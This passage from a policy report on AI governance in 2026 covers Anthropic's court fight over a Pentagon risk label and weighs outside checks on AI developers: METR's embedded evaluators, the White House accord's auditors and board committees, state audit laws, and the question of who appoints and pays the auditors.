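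Neither the Pentagon nor the company should hold the veto alone. The Pentagon would be checking itself, and the company could block a lawful operation without being accountable to anyone. If Congress wrote the limits into law, the Pentagon could no longer avoid them by changing suppliers. Courts would then have to enforce the limits, and this case suggests they may hesitate. The Washington court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

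One of the three judges dissented from that ruling, arguing that the 2018 law also requires a malicious motive. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A former CIA director, Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, while a think tank aligned with Trump opposed it. The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive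 in three major cases since 2018.

### Outside checks in 2026

The Pentagon dispute concerned what a customer may do with AI. Other arrangements made in 2026 are meant to let outsiders check the developers. Whether the outsiders can do so depends largely on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, roughly the same access as its own employees. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks at the company and use its internal tools, though they can't see customers' data, protected exchanges with lawyers or, usually, the design of the models. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may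 say publicly if it thinks the cuts went too far. Under the principles in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, has four layers. Each company promises to:

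1. monitor its models during training and use
2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The one-page document is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't say who the auditors will be.

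The accord's checks were still mostly promises in early December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

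A bank examiner makes a useful comparison, and Anthropic uses it too, while admitting that it isn't perfect:

| Outside check | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Not meant to depend on Anthropic financially | Presumably Anthropic, since the arrangement is voluntary |
| The accord's external auditor | The company | The company | The company |
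| The accord's board committee | The board | The company | The board, or whoever controls the shareholders' votes |
| A federal examiner at a large US bank | A government agency | Banks, through compulsory fees | The agency |

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, notes that AI companies will choose their own auditors and that the auditors won't need a license. An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient with the company. A bank also pays for its examiner, but it can't choose or dismiss the examiner.

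In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment, published in 2013, that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund. The effect might be smaller, because repeating a judgement about whether a model is dangerous is much harder than repeating a measurement of smoke.

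The board committee is the only one of these checks that can give the company orders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace the directors on the committee that is meant to check him. Adding more layers under the accord would not change this.

Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their promises, which would add an outside body with enforcement powers. But under the *Slaughter* ruling, a president can dismiss the commissioners at will, and Crowell & Moring lists the commission's chairman among the leaders of the president's AI task force. A president could have the commission leave a friendly company alone and pursue one that had refused him.

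State laws go further than the accord because companies can't withdraw from them. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors. Together, such rules can stop a company from abandoning its audits or hiring unqualified auditors. But if a company still chooses and pays its auditor from an approved group, it keeps much of its influence over what the auditor reports. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would also involve independent evaluation.

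METR and the accord's external auditors can discover and report a problem, but neither has a vote on whether a company trains or releases a model. They become part of a threshold only if someone with the power to stop the company acts on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo evaluates AI models itself, so it has an interest in strong evaluators, but it is right about the need for influence. Forethought proposes requiring a developer to get approval before its most dangerous projects, which would make an observer part of the threshold by giving it the power to block them.
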